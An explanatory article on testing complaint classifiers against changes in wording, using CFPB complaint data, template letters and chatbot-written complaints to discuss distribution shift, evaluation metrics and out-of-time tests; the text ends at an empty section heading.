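# Testing complaint classifiers against changes in wording

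## What a complaint classifier does and why wording matters

A complaint classifier is a model that labels a complaint based on its text, for example by product, issue, urgency or remedy. Banks, regulators and other organizations use them because complaints arrive faster than people can read them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that takes complaints about banks, lenders and credit bureaus, received about 352,400 complaints in 2019 and more than 6.6 million in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026).

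A classifier learns from labelled past complaints. It learns how those people described their problems, and it can fail when someone describes the same problem in other words. Much of the published evidence on this comes from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which for years published complaint narratives, the free-text part where people describe what happened. The bureau has since decided to stop, as American Banker reported in *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*, so this evidence is ageing.

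### From submission to action

Suppose a customer finds $400 missing from her checking account and complains to the CFPB. On the online form, she chooses a product and an issue from lists, then describes in free text what happened and what resolution she wants (CFPB, *Consumer Response System v.2*, 2024). Staff type in complaints that arrive by post or telephone. The bureau forwards the complaint to the company, nearly always within a day. The company should answer within 15 days, or within 60 if it needs longer, and it closes the case under a heading such as "monetary relief", "non-monetary relief" or "explanation".

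This narrative now has three labels, none of them produced by a model. The customer chose the product and the issue, so a classifier trained on those labels learns consumers' choices, including the mistaken ones. The company chose the closing category. When CFPB staff found that a company had chosen the wrong one, it had most often picked "explanation" for a case in which the consumer had received relief. A model trained on these records to predict relief will learn from those errors too.

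Organisations use classifiers when nobody has labelled a complaint, or when the label is too coarse to act on. The insurer and bank USAA sorts complaint text partly by machine and partly by hand, according to Harris's *USAA combines manual, AI-driven language analysis to review complaints*. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory 2025* lists a tool, in operation since 2019, that groups CFPB narratives into topics for analysts. The label matters more in the US health insurance exchange, where it helps determine what action a case needs and which caseworker or insurer receives it. *Exchange Complaints Review Categorization ML/AI*, an entry in the US health department's inventory of AI systems, describes a contractor that receives hundreds of complaints a day from a call centre and needs up to ten minutes to read and categorise each one. Since October 2024 a model has sorted them "based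 on keywords".

A wrong label there can delay medical treatment, since one stated purpose of the routing is to get people the treatment they need. At the CFPB, a complaint that reaches the wrong company goes back to the bureau for another review. The customer can't easily try again in clearer words, because people generally can't submit a second complaint about the same problem, according to CFPB's *Submit a complaint about a financial product or service*. Wrong labels also affect later decisions. Consumers report money lost to scammers under both checking accounts and money transfers. In 2025 companies paid monetary relief in 10% of checking and savings complaints and in 2% of complaints about money transfers and similar services. A remedy classifier that uses the product label will rate the same $400 theft differently under each label.

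Misclassified complaints cause second readings and missed deadlines for the organisation, and produce counts that hide patterns from the people who are supposed to notice them. The size of these effects is hard to estimate. HHS published no error rate for its model, and when asked whether performance metrics had been open to review inside the agency, it answered "No documentation is available".

Sometimes the first label is whether a message is a complaint. According to a legal note on Mondaq, the rules of the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) don't require a customer to use the word "complaint" or "dispute", or to put anything in writing. AdviserVoice's *Think your clients aren’t complaining?* (2026) gives the example of a client who has had to chase the same request three times and is almost certainly complaining. Messages about serious subjects can also lack the usual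 vocabulary. American Banker's *AI enables banks to spot bias claims in customers' complaints* quotes a consumer who echoed George Floyd's words, telling a financial company "you all will not let me breathe", a sentence that a search for "discrimination" would miss.

### How classifiers turn text into a label

The simplest method counts words. Each narrative becomes a long list of numbers, one for every word in the vocabulary, and most of them are zero. The usual number is tf-idf (term frequency–inverse document frequency):

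tf-idf(w, d) = TF(w, d) × log(D / D_w)

Here TF(w, d) is how often word w occurs in narrative d, D is the number of narratives, and D_w is the number of narratives that contain w. With natural logarithms, a word found in 100 of 10,000 narratives gets a factor of 4.6, and a word found in all of them gets zero. A linear model, such as logistic regression or a linear support vector machine (SVM), multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and assigns the label if the total reaches a threshold. Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the trees before it, and a word's effect can depend on which other words are present. Both kinds of model ignore word order and any word that never occurred in training. *Robustness Tests of NLP Machine Learning Models* (Singh, Jindal and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the model risk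 group at Wells Fargo, describes these older models as very popular in regulated businesses. Its SVM and boosted trees each reached 88% accuracy in sorting CFPB complaints into four product groups.

Word embeddings replace each word with a vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers learned from a large body of general text. Words that occur in similar surroundings get similar vectors, so the vectors for "charge" and "fee" are close even if the training complaints contain only one of the two words. A classifier can average the vectors in a narrative, or a small neural network can scan them in order, a few words at a time. Singh and colleagues built a scanning network and got 87%, no better than the word counts. Embeddings should help mostly with words that the training complaints lack, and an ordinary test set contains few of those.

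A transformer is a neural network that computes a vector for each word from all the other words in the passage, so "agreed" gets one vector after "never" and another after "gladly". Developers first train it on general text, for instance by having it fill in missing words, and then fine-tune it, or train it further, on labelled complaints. It breaks rare words into pieces, which helps it handle misspellings. Many transformers accept only a limited length of text, which long complaints can exceed. In *Performance of diverse evaluation metrics in NLP-based assessment and text generation*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2025) used another language model to shorten each CFPB narrative to at most 128 words before classifying it. A tester should know about such a step because a summary can omit a phrase that affects the classification.

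Large language models can classify complaints without being trained on any. The user writes a prompt that lists and explains the labels and includes the narrative, and the model returns a label. *Learning Dispute Structure for Settlement Prediction in Financial ADR* (2026), a study of financial disputes settled outside the courts, adds the five most similar past cases to each prompt, along with their labels and outcomes. Only 3,042 of its 10,307 cases had a label for the kind of dispute, which was one reason for prompting a model instead of fine-tuning one. Because the prompt is part of the classifier, changing the instructions or the retrieved cases can change the label even if the complaint stays the same.

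### A worked example

Suppose a linear classifier sends complaints to a bank's fraud team when they score at least 1.0. To keep the sums easy, each word counts as 1 if it is present. "Unauthorised" has a weight of 1.2, "payment" has a weight of 0.3, and every other word has a weight of zero.

| Narrative | Score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Unauthorised payment" | 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5 | caught |
| "I never agreed to this payment" | 0.3 | missed |

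Both customers report the same thing. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would catch the second complaint, but it would also send the fraud team every narrative containing the word "payment", including "my payment arrived a day late". No threshold separates the two cases. The classifier's designer could add word pairs such as "never agreed" to the vocabulary, but this works only for pairs that occur in the training complaints. It would not help when another customer writes "I didn't OK this" or misspells "unauthorised". Gao and colleagues list slang, misspellings and divergent terminology among the ordinary features of CFPB narratives.

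An embedding model has a better chance, because "agreed" probably lies close to "authorised". Words can be close because they have similar meanings, but also because they occur in similar contexts, as words with opposite meanings often do. Averaging over the whole narrative also gives "never" very little weight. "I agreed to this payment and it never arrived" uses nearly the same words but belongs to a different team.

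A fine-tuned transformer can tell those two sentences apart, but whether it does depends on the complaints it learned from. If almost every fraud complaint in the training set contained "unauthorised", the model could get the training labels right from that word alone, and fine-tuning would have done little to make it use anything else. A current large language model would very likely get "I never agreed to this payment" right, but it has more difficulty when the label depends on the organisation's own rules. Many of the people who complained to the CFPB about lost money had made the transfer themselves, at a scammer's prompting, and companies often turned them down, saying they had authorised it. To decide whether "I sent it because he said he was from the bank" describes an unauthorised payment, a model needs the category definitions in its prompt, just as a careful human reader would need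 to see them.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the complaints a classifier was trained on and those it now receives. Write x for the text of a complaint and y for its correct label. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of text and label, and it factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

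Covariate shift is a change in p(x), the distribution of texts, while p(y | x), the correct label for any given text, stays the same. For example, customers start writing "I never agreed to this payment" instead of "unauthorised payment", but both complaints still belong with the fraud team.

Label shift is a change in p(y), the shares of the labels, while p(x | y), the way people write each kind of complaint, stays the same. Credit reporting made up about 38% of the complaints in the CFPB database that Singh and colleagues downloaded in December 2020, based on their counts per category. It made up 88% of the complaints that the CFPB received in 2025. The two figures use slightly different categories and ways of counting, and the writing surely changed too, so this is label shift mixed with something else. A hospital or a telephone company may never see a shift this large.

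Even pure label shift, where only the proportions of complaint types change, can make a classifier's flags less reliable. If a classifier finds 90% of the fraud complaints and wrongly flags 5% of the others, about 82% of the flagged complaints are fraud when fraud is 20% of the intake. When fraud is 2% of the intake, that share falls to about 27%, although the classifier treats each complaint exactly as before.

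Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), meaning that the same text now has a different correct label. For example, the Australian definition of a complaint now includes posts on a firm's own social media channel if the firm can identify and contact the person, according to a note on Mondaq. An angry comment that previously fell outside the definition can now meet it with the same wording. Changes in remedies are harder to interpret. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief*, found that companies paid monetary relief in roughly 25–30% of "managing an account" complaints in the earlier years of their CFPB data, and in around 10–15% more recently. If the narratives had stayed the same, that would be concept shift, but the mix of cases under the heading may also have changed.

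The difference matters because concept shift can occur without any change in the texts. In that case, monitoring incoming narratives will not reveal it, so someone has to label new complaints under the current rules.

### Accuracy, recall and flip rate

Let f(x) be the label that the classifier gives to text x, and let 1[…] equal 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. For n complaints and K categories:

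accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

recall for category c = Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) = c and yᵢ = c] / Σᵢ 1[yᵢ = c]

macro-averaged recall = (1/K) Σ_c (recall for category c)

Accuracy is the share of all complaints that the classifier labels correctly. Recall is the share of a category's complaints that it labels correctly. The macro average gives every category the same weight, regardless of size. In the test set of Singh and colleagues, 172 of the 2,147 complaints belonged to "account or service". A classifier that mislabelled all of them and got everything else right would have an accuracy of 92%, higher than that of any model in the study, but a macro-averaged recall of 75%.

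Something similar happens with real complaints. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *NLP-based detection of systematic anomalies among the narratives of consumer complaints*, trained models to predict which of 2,849 card complaints against Bank of America had ended in relief. They called the 1,051 complaints that ended in relief "meritorious". The first two columns for the trained models come from their paper, and the rest are calculated from its figures.

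| Model | Accuracy | Recall, relief | Recall, no relief | Macro-averaged recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always answers "no relief" | 63% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Logistic regression on tf-idf | 67% | 15% | 98% | 57% |
| Small neural network on tf-idf | 58% | 36% | 71% | 53% |

An accuracy of 67% is only four percentage points higher than the 63% a model gets by ignoring the text. The neural network finds more than twice as many of the relief cases, but mostly because it flags more complaints of every kind. About 42% of the complaints it flags ended in relief, compared with 37% of the whole set. Relief is hard to predict from the narratives because customers write them, while companies decide whether to grant relief. Recall for product labels is usually a better test of whether a model captures the meaning of the text.

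The flip rate needs pairs of texts that mean the same thing. For m pairs (xⱼ, xⱼ′):

flip rate = (1/m) Σⱼ 1[f(xⱼ) ≠ f(xⱼ′)]

In the worked example, the two narratives about the same payment are one such pair, and the classifier flips on it. Accuracy can hide these flips. A classifier with two labels could score 80% on both the original and the rewritten texts while flipping on anything from none to 40% of the pairs, because new errors can cancel out corrected ones. The flip rate is not enough by itself either, because the model that always answers "no relief" never flips. A test therefore also needs positive controls, which are edits that change a relevant fact and should change the label.

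### Why a random split tests neither drift nor attack

Wording can change without anyone intending to confuse a classifier, as when customers pick up a new phrase or copy a letter from a website. The tester then wants to know how many of the complaints that arrive will get the wrong label. An adversarial example is a text that somebody has altered on purpose so that the classifier mislabels it, although a human reader would give it the same label as before. Here the tester wants to know whether any such alteration exists for a given complaint. This is a question about the worst case, where a classifier can do badly even if it does well on average. Singh and colleagues found that replacing randomly chosen words barely hurt their word-count models, while replacing the words with the most influence on the model hurt them badly. A complainant who invents a theft to get a faster answer intends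 to mislead, but has not written an adversarial example, because the changed facts would mislead a human reader too.

The most common way to test a classifier is to shuffle old complaints, train on some and test on the rest. Gao and colleagues did this 500 times with their Bank of America complaints, using about 60% for training each time. Repeating the shuffle makes the result depend less on any one split. It cannot introduce a shift in wording between the training and test parts, because both are drawn from the same pool of complaints, dated December 2011 to June 2023. A phrase that first became common in 2022 is therefore likely to appear in both parts. If a group of complaints came from one source letter, near-copies end up in both parts, and the classifier's score rises because it is tested on text it has effectively been trained on. The shuffle also doesn't test the classifier against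 wording chosen to exploit its weaknesses, since the people who wrote those complaints could not have aimed their wording at a classifier that did not yet exist.

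## How the wording of complaints changes

A shuffled test set can't contain a phrase that nobody had used yet, so a tester needs to know how quickly wording changes and why. The CFPB is the best-measured case. Its intake grew from 352,400 complaints in 2019 to 994,000 in 2021, 1,657,600 in 2023, 3,187,900 in 2024 and 6,635,400 in 2025, with more than half of the growth coming in the last year.

Nearly all the growth came from credit reporting, the business of keeping files on how people repay their debts. Its three largest companies are Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, known as the credit bureaus. Credit reporting complaints rose by 3,654% between 2019 and 2025, to about 5.8 million, or 88% of the total. Other complaints rose about fourfold.

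This changes the average wording of the intake even if people write about mortgages exactly as they did before. It also means that a random sample contains few complaints about other products. Of 1,000 complaints drawn at random from the 2025 intake, about 875 would concern credit reporting, 58 debt collection, 16 checking or savings accounts and five mortgages. Five complaints are too few to show whether a classifier still classifies mortgage complaints correctly.

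### New terms

New vocabulary can appear in complaints suddenly. McKenna (2026), in *How the CFPB Complaint Database Was Overrun by Credit Washers*, traced several examples through the CFPB's published narratives. McKenna, an industry commentator on fraud, prepared and wrote up the results with an AI model, Claude Fable 5, and published them on his own site without peer review, so his counts deserve some caution until someone else repeats them.

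One of his cases involves Cash App, a payment app owned by Block. On 16 January 2025 the CFPB took action against Block, and a template complaint citing that action appeared the same day. The next day 9,793 copies arrived. If a classifier had been trained on complaints from 2024, its training data would have included the app's name but not this template.

Another case is Section 605B of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the US law on credit files. It requires a credit bureau to block an entry within four business days after a consumer submits an identity theft report. McKenna counted 52 narratives that cited the section in 2015 and 140,101 in 2025. The underlying complaint, that an account on the file belongs to a thief, is old. The wording changed but the correct label presumably didn't, so this is mostly covariate shift. A word-count model trained on the 2015 narratives would probably ignore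 "605B".

Terms can also disappear. A letter invoking "estoppel by silence", a legal doctrine under which a failure to speak can count against someone, had circulated since the early 2000s. For a decade, the CFPB received at most a few hundred complaints a month that used it. After a TikTok video in November 2024 and a paid community post in January 2025, people filed it 28,263 times in a year, with a peak of 686 in one day, and then filings collapsed. A team that retrained its classifier on 2025 complaints would have taught it a phrase that was already falling out of use.

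All three counts track letters that people copied, so they give little idea of how quickly the name of a new app or scam spreads among people who write their own.

### Changes to the intake form

The complaint form affects what people write and how often the same text appears. CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) explains that in April 2017 the bureau began letting people name up to four companies in one submission. The bureau sends a separate complaint to each company, so one person who finds the same error on three credit files can produce three complaints with identical narratives.

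The 2026 changes mostly concern credit reporting. On 4 February the CFPB added pages of warnings to the portal, telling people to notify a credit bureau before filing a complaint about it, according to National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt*. People must now also certify that their information is true, and that they have already contacted the credit bureau or no longer have a dispute pending. If the credit bureau reports that the person never disputed the entry with it, the CFPB stops processing the complaint, according to Native Finance's *CFPB Tightens Complaint Portal Rules for Credit Report Disputes*.

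The CFPB announced a wider overhaul on 24 June (Mondaq, *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul Of Consumer Complaint System*, 2026). Anyone who creates an online account must verify an email address and a mobile number. People who file for someone else get new categories for declaring the relationship, and the CFPB also plans to check addresses.

Nobody seems to have measured how these changes affected the narratives, and outsiders will find it hard to do so now that the CFPB has decided to stop publishing them. The changes could still cause classification errors. The CFPB's issue list includes "incorrect information on your report" and, separately, a problem with a credit bureau's investigation into an existing problem. If a classifier has learned to associate "I already disputed this" with the second issue, and the warnings prompt everyone to mention an earlier dispute, the classifier may start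 assigning ordinary complaints about incorrect information to the second issue.

Remedy labels also change, though less visibly. The CFPB learned that companies used different definitions of "closed with non-monetary relief", and it issued a new manual to standardise them. This is concept shift, because the same narrative, followed by the same company action, may now get a different closing category.

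### Copied letters

McKenna's main finding is about duplicates among 3,837,184 published narratives received between March 2015 and July 2026. He put the narratives in a standard form, with lower case, single spaces, and placeholders for dates, dollar amounts, other numbers and the CFPB's redactions. He counted narratives as exact copies if they were identical in this form. He also grouped narratives of at least 200 characters into template families if their text was at least 82% similar, character by character.

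| Measure | Narratives | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact copy of at least one other narrative | 1,649,243 | 43.0% of all |
| In a template family | 2,057,386 | 60.7% of those with 200 characters or more |
| In a family spanning at least three states and three dates | 1,328,263 | 39.2% of those with 200 characters or more |
| In one of the 204 families with 1,000 members or more | 886,847 | 23.1% of all |

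The share of exact copies rose from 3.2% of the narratives received in 2015 to 59.3% of those received in 2025. This figure is hard to interpret alone, because if every complainant wrote an original letter and sent it to all three credit bureaus, every narrative would be an exact copy of another. In one Fort Worth postcode with many duplicates, McKenna found 4,488 narratives, but only about 2,477 if each letter is counted once per day.

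The figure for families that span three states and three dates is the better measure, because one person complaining to several companies wouldn't produce that pattern. It rose from 0.7% of comparable narratives in 2015 to 54.2% in 2025. About 90% of the complaints in these families name one of the three credit bureaus, compared with 40% of the rest.

Coincidence can't explain much of this. McKenna trained a model to predict the next character of a narrative and measured its remaining uncertainty at 2.44 bits per character. The chance that a second person independently writes the same n characters is then roughly 2^(−2.44n), or about 1 in 10^707 for an average narrative of 963 characters. Even at 1 bit per character, which would make coincidence far more likely, his 7.4 trillion possible pairs of narratives would yield chance matches only between texts shorter than about 43 characters. People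 share stock phrases, so the exact odds mean little, but the 150 most copied letters are all much longer than that.

Many copies aren't exact. The largest family has 93,287 complaints in 32,617 wordings, apparently because software inserts each customer's list of accounts into a fixed letter. In another family, whose complaints cite Section 605B, 9,345 of 9,617 have unique wording. Deleting exact duplicates would leave about 97% of that family in place, so testers who want to keep near-copies from inflating a score also have to search for similar texts. Cruder software swaps in synonyms without regard for meaning. One identity theft letter, filed 8,397 times, includes the claim that the disputed records "connect with no exchanges acquiring any possession of goods".

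Shared text doesn't show that a claim is false, as McKenna points out. Two of the templates, with 2,572 copies between them, are a sample letter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), another US consumer protection agency, with "dispute" changed to "delete". A real victim of identity theft might well look for a letter to copy. Original wording doesn't show that a claim is true either, since someone can dispute an accurate debt in their own words. A classifier that uses only the narrative can't distinguish an honest copy of a letter from a dishonest one, because the words are the same.

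McKenna is less careful about outcomes, and concludes that the strategy works without accounting for the mix of products. Companies closed 45.8% of the complaints in the three-state families with non-monetary relief, compared with 20.6% of the others. But those families consist overwhelmingly of complaints about credit bureaus, which often end in non-monetary relief anyway. In 2025 companies closed 40% of all credit reporting complaints that way, compared with 5% of complaints about checking and savings accounts. Some of the gap must therefore come from the mix of products. Measuring how much comes from the letters would require a comparison within credit reporting.

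His counts also cover only complaints with published narratives, which make up 22.4% of the database. All of these complaints came through the web form from people who agreed to publication. Complaints made by telephone or post may contain far fewer templates.

### Estimating how much text comes from chatbots

It's hard to tell whether a chatbot wrote a particular complaint. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead estimated the share of machine-assisted text in a whole population of complaints, using a method they had developed earlier for reviews of scientific papers.

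An analyst can estimate what share of sentences a chatbot wrote without identifying which ones. Suppose the word "rectify" appears in 1% of sentences that people write and 11% of those that a chatbot writes. If it appears in 2.5% of this month's sentences, that would be consistent with people having written 85% of them and the chatbot 15%, because 0.85 × 1% + 0.15 × 11% = 2.5%.

The real method does this with many words at once. Let P(x) be the probability of sentence x in human writing, estimated from texts that predate ChatGPT, and let Q(x) be its probability in text that a language model produced for the purpose. If α is the machine-assisted share, a sentence in the mixture has probability

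(1 − α) · P(x) + α · Q(x)

The estimate is the value of α that makes the month's n sentences most probable, which means the value that maximises

Σᵢ log[(1 − α) · P(xᵢ) + α · Q(xᵢ)]

Liang and colleagues used this method to estimate how much of the text in 687,241 CFPB complaints was written with help from a language model. For complaints filed before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the estimate was 1.5%, which they treat as the method's false-positive rate. It rose to 15.3% in August 2023 and 17.7% in August 2024.

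The researchers tested the method on mixtures of human and machine-written complaints in known proportions. Its estimates of the machine-written share were consistently about two percentage points too high: 1.8% when the true share was zero, 12.2% when it was 10%, and 19.4% when it was 17.5%. If the same error applies to the real complaints, the true share in August 2024 was somewhat under 16%.

Other errors push the estimate down. The method misses machine text that a person has heavily edited and text from models that imitate human writing well, so Liang and colleagues suggest reading their figures as a lower bound. The slow growth after August 2023 may mean that most people who wanted to use a chatbot were already using one, or that newer chatbots became harder to detect.

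Because people reuse templates, the share of sentences that the method estimates can differ a lot from the share of complainants who used a chatbot. McKenna quotes a florid identity theft letter that people filed 5,097 times. It opens "In the quiet humdrum of everyday life", and he takes it to be AI prose. If he is right, a single request to a chatbot may account for thousands of machine-written complaints.

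The change was also much larger in some places than in others. Between January and August 2024 the estimate was 29.2% in Arkansas and 2.6% in West Virginia, although small samples in some states make the extremes unreliable. In highly urban areas it levelled off at 18.2%, compared with 10.9% elsewhere. A classifier that is less accurate on chatbot prose would therefore make more mistakes on complaints from places where such prose is more common, and a national average would not show this difference.

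Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, instead scored each complaint with an AI detector. They counted a complaint as machine-written only if it scored at least 99%, and 9.8% of complaints did by March 2024. Their figure is lower than that of Liang and colleagues at least partly because the threshold is strict. Testers can use scores for individual complaints to pick out those that are likely machine-written and check the classifier on them separately, which they can't do with a population estimate.

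The paper by Shin and colleagues is newer, but its data end earlier. Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for complaints from 2025 or 2026. McKenna found 103 narratives in which people had left in the chatbot's opening line, such as "Sure, I can help you with that", but this count misses complaints from which people deleted that line.

### Whether better writing changes the outcome

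A chatbot can reword a complaint without changing the facts. Shin and colleagues studied whether companies respond differently when it does. After ChatGPT's release, 49.3% of likely machine-written complaints ended in some form of relief, compared with 39.9% of likely human-written ones.

People who use chatbots may differ from people who don't, so the researchers used two facts about the complainant's postcode: how many households have internet access, and how many residents speak a language other than English at home. They assumed that these facts make chatbot use more likely but have no other effect on relief. On that assumption, they estimated that using a chatbot raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9). Neither fact predicted relief in complaints from before ChatGPT, which supports the assumption.

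Template letters might still distort Shin and colleagues' result. They also cluster by place, and many spread only after ChatGPT appeared, so a check on complaints from before then couldn't detect their influence. According to McKenna, people in six postcodes in El Paso, a largely Spanish-speaking city, filed about one in seven exact copies of the most common letter, and 61.1% of that letter's copies ended in non-monetary relief. Shin and colleagues controlled for the issue, the product and the content of each narrative, which should remove some of this problem but perhaps not all.

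In the first of their experiments, which don't depend on postcodes, they used ChatGPT to make 20 real complaints clearer, more coherent or more professional. The 301 participants each read five complaints, some edited and some not, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to offer monetary compensation. Edited complaints scored 0.31 points higher. In the second experiment, with 303 people who had worked in finance and had a degree, the difference was 0.32. In the third, with 406 people and a new set of complaints whose edited and original versions were about equally long, it fell to 0.17.

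These effects are modest but not trivial. In a pilot study, complaints that had actually won monetary relief scored about 0.5 points higher than complaints that hadn't. However, the compensation was hypothetical, and the participants weren't handling complaints for a company with its own rules and budget.

The result matters most for classifiers that predict a remedy. Editing a complaint for clarity shouldn't change its product or issue, so a classifier that gives the two versions different labels for either is wrong about at least one of them. But if a company's staff grant relief more often to well-written complaints, a model that predicts relief may label two versions of the same facts differently and be right about both. An organisation would still have to decide whether to reproduce that preference, and Shin and colleagues suggest that agencies might audit companies for it.

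### The dispute over the surge

The CFPB attributes the surge in credit reporting complaints to several overlapping causes: credit repair firms that use the complaint process in their business, influencers who urge followers to complain, AI tools that act for individuals, and businesses that dispute accurate entries to raise people's credit scores. In its annual report, it also accuses "bad actors" of using language models and AI agents to flood the system. The CFPB added other causes in its December 2025 report, including more people using the process, more complaints per session and more people coming back.

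Consumer advocates disagree. The National Consumer Law Center, a US advocacy group, maintains that the volume of complaints reflects serious and persistent problems in credit reporting, and that the new warnings and identity checks may make people with legitimate complaints give up, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System* (2026). A letter from US senators, published by the Office of Senator Kim (2026), cites a 2024 Consumer Reports study in which 44% of people found at least one error on their credit report and 27% found errors that might affect their creditworthiness. Critics have also noticed that the new notice, according to Cooley's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal*, largely follows wording that an industry trade group had proposed.

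Widespread errors would explain why millions of people have something to complain about. But to explain an increase of more than 3,600% in six years, errors would have to have multiplied too, and a single survey can't show that. Easier filing, with templates and software, explains the growth much better, though it doesn't establish how many of the complaints are false.

The other figures don't settle the question either. The three credit bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. Advocates can read this as corrected errors, and the industry as accurate debts erased under pressure. Companies returned about 469,800 complaints in 2025 because they suspected fraud by the consumer, but one credit bureau made more than 90% of those returns, so the number may reflect that company's policy as much as the complaints. Mondaq's *Consumer Complaint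 Narratives, Controversial From The Start, No Longer Included* (2026) reports no similar surge in the FTC's complaint data for fiscal 2025. This suggests that something about the CFPB's process attracts the complaints. It could be the opportunity for abuse, or that the CFPB gets people an answer from the company.

A tester can label a complaint by product or issue without taking a side, but needs to decide what the test should count. An organisation that has to route every complaint should keep the templates in, since each copy needs a correct label. One that uses the labels to estimate how many kinds of problem people have should count each template family separately, or a few hundred letters will dominate the result. Excluding the templates as presumed fraud would also exclude complaints from genuine victims who copied a letter.

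### Outside US finance

Credit reporting is an unusual subject for complaints because certain legal phrases can trigger a duty to act, the same error can appear in three companies' files, and an industry makes money by getting entries removed. A hospital or telephone company may receive few template letters unless a campaign or claims firm circulates one.

The rise in chatbot prose probably extends to other collections of complaints, since Liang and colleagues found similar rises in three kinds of text unrelated to complaints. They estimated that chatbot prose made up about 24% of the text in company press releases on one platform and 13.7% in United Nations press releases by late 2024. In job advertisements from small firms, the share was mostly between 5% and 10% by October 2023. Their analysis focused on English, so it gives little guidance on complaints in other languages.

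Outside US finance, the evidence on complaints themselves concerns what chatbots can do. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), several chatbots and a human expert each drafted a complaint for a client who had got food poisoning from a restaurant drink. Readers were as likely to think a human had written the draft by Claude 3, an Anthropic model, as they were to think so of the expert's draft. *Grahak-Nyay* (2025) describes a chatbot designed to guide Indian consumers through the complaint process. Indian complaint offices may already receive a good deal of chatbot-written text, but neither study measured the wording of the complaints they receive.

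## Testing on later complaints

In an out-of-time test, a developer trains the classifier on complaints received up to a cutoff date and scores it on complaints received afterwards. Of the tests that use only past complaints, this one comes closest to real use. The score can still be misleading, because category names change, people reuse letters and the mix of complaints shifts. A tester has to account for all three before attributing a high or low score to the classifier.

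### Fixing the cutoff

The split should follow the date the organisation received each complaint. With a cutoff of 31 December 2024, nothing from 2025 may influence the model's vocabulary, tf-idf weights or thresholds, or the choice between candidate models. A team that tries ten models and keeps the one that does best on the 2025 complaints has in effect trained on them. It should choose the model using complaints from the last few months before the cutoff, then test it once on the 2025 complaints.

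A test on later complaints also needs to account for when each label became available. Companies can take 60 days to answer, so a CFPB complaint received on 20 December may have no remedy label until February, and a model trained on 31 December couldn't have learned from it. Training only on cases that had already closed would favor quick closures, which may differ from slow ones. For a remedy classifier, the simplest solution is to leave out complaints received in the 60 days before the cutoff.

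A pretrained language model has its own training cutoff. If its general training text ran to mid-2025, that text already contained the new apps and scams of early 2025, so complaints from those months are new only relative to the fine-tuning data. Tests that prompt a large language model should use complaints newer than the model.

If complaints are seasonal, the test period should also cover a full year. An energy supplier that trains on winter complaints and tests on summer ones will measure the effect of the season together with the effect of time passing.

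### Matching old and new category names

The complaints that Singh and colleagues downloaded in December 2020 carried 18 product names, several of which overlapped. There were 89,190 complaints under "Credit card", 3,819 under "Prepaid card" and 96,639 under "Credit card or prepaid card". A classifier trained only on the separate names cannot predict the combined one, so a test that ignored the overlap would mark it wrong on every complaint filed under the combined name. Singh and colleagues merged the 18 names into four groups and put all three card names under "Card".

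After this merger, no test can show whether the classifier tells credit cards from prepaid cards. Merging also doesn't help when an old category has to be divided. The same download has 31,604 complaints under "Consumer Loan", and some would probably fit "Vehicle loan or lease" and others "Payday loan, title loan, or personal loan". A table of names can't separate these, so someone has to read them or the tester has to settle for a broad "Loan" category. The tester should choose the mapping before looking at any scores, because merging two categories that a classifier confuses always raises its accuracy.

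Another option is to start the sample after the last change to the complaint form. The CFPB changed the product and issue options on its form on 24 August 2023, so *Distributional sentiment modeling and anomaly detection for consumer complaint assessment* (Gao, Yang and Zhang, 2026) uses complaints from 1 September 2023 onwards. That still left 2,280,111 complaints by the end of June 2026, but a small ombudsman that did the same might have only a few hundred.

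Mapping corrects only the category names. *The CFPB's trove of customer complaint data must be preserved*, an opinion piece in American Banker, argues that the bureau's revised menus changed how consumers express their concerns. If so, a cutoff on the day of the revision would mix the effect of the new form with the effect of time, and a tester would do better to set the cutoff some months before or after it.

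### Copied letters on both sides of the cutoff

Splitting complaints by date doesn't keep copies of the same letter on one side of the split, because a letter that people file in December will often still be arriving in January. In the CFPB data, some template families contain tens of thousands of complaints.

Suppose 40% of the test texts have copies in the training set. The classifier gets 0.99 of the copies right and 0.80 of the fresh texts. Its accuracy is then

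0.40 × 0.99 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.876

The classifier's 87.6% accuracy is an average over copies of the campaign letter and fresh texts, and it doesn't describe performance on either group. If the letter campaign ended and copies fell to 10% of the intake, accuracy would fall to 81.9% even if the classifier stayed the same. Copies can also change which of two classifiers ranks higher. A rival that scores 90% on copies and 84% on fresh texts has a lower overall accuracy, 86.4%, but is the better choice for anyone worried about new wording.

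To find the copies, a tester can put the narratives in a standard form, as McKenna did, then check which runs of, say, five words each pair shares. Narratives that share most of their runs go into the same family. Reading some of the matched pairs is worthwhile, because a loose threshold will group complaints that share only a legal paragraph.

The tester then assigns each family to the side of the cutoff where its earliest member falls. If a letter first appeared before the cutoff, the tester removes its later copies from the test set. Deleting the earlier copies from the training set would also prevent overlap between the two sets, but the test would then measure a slightly weaker classifier than the one the organisation would have used.

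Testers can use the score with copies included to estimate how well routing will work, and the score without them to see how the classifier handles text it wasn't trained on. The two scores may hardly differ where template letters are rare, but testers have to look for copies to find out.

### Relabelling a sample by hand

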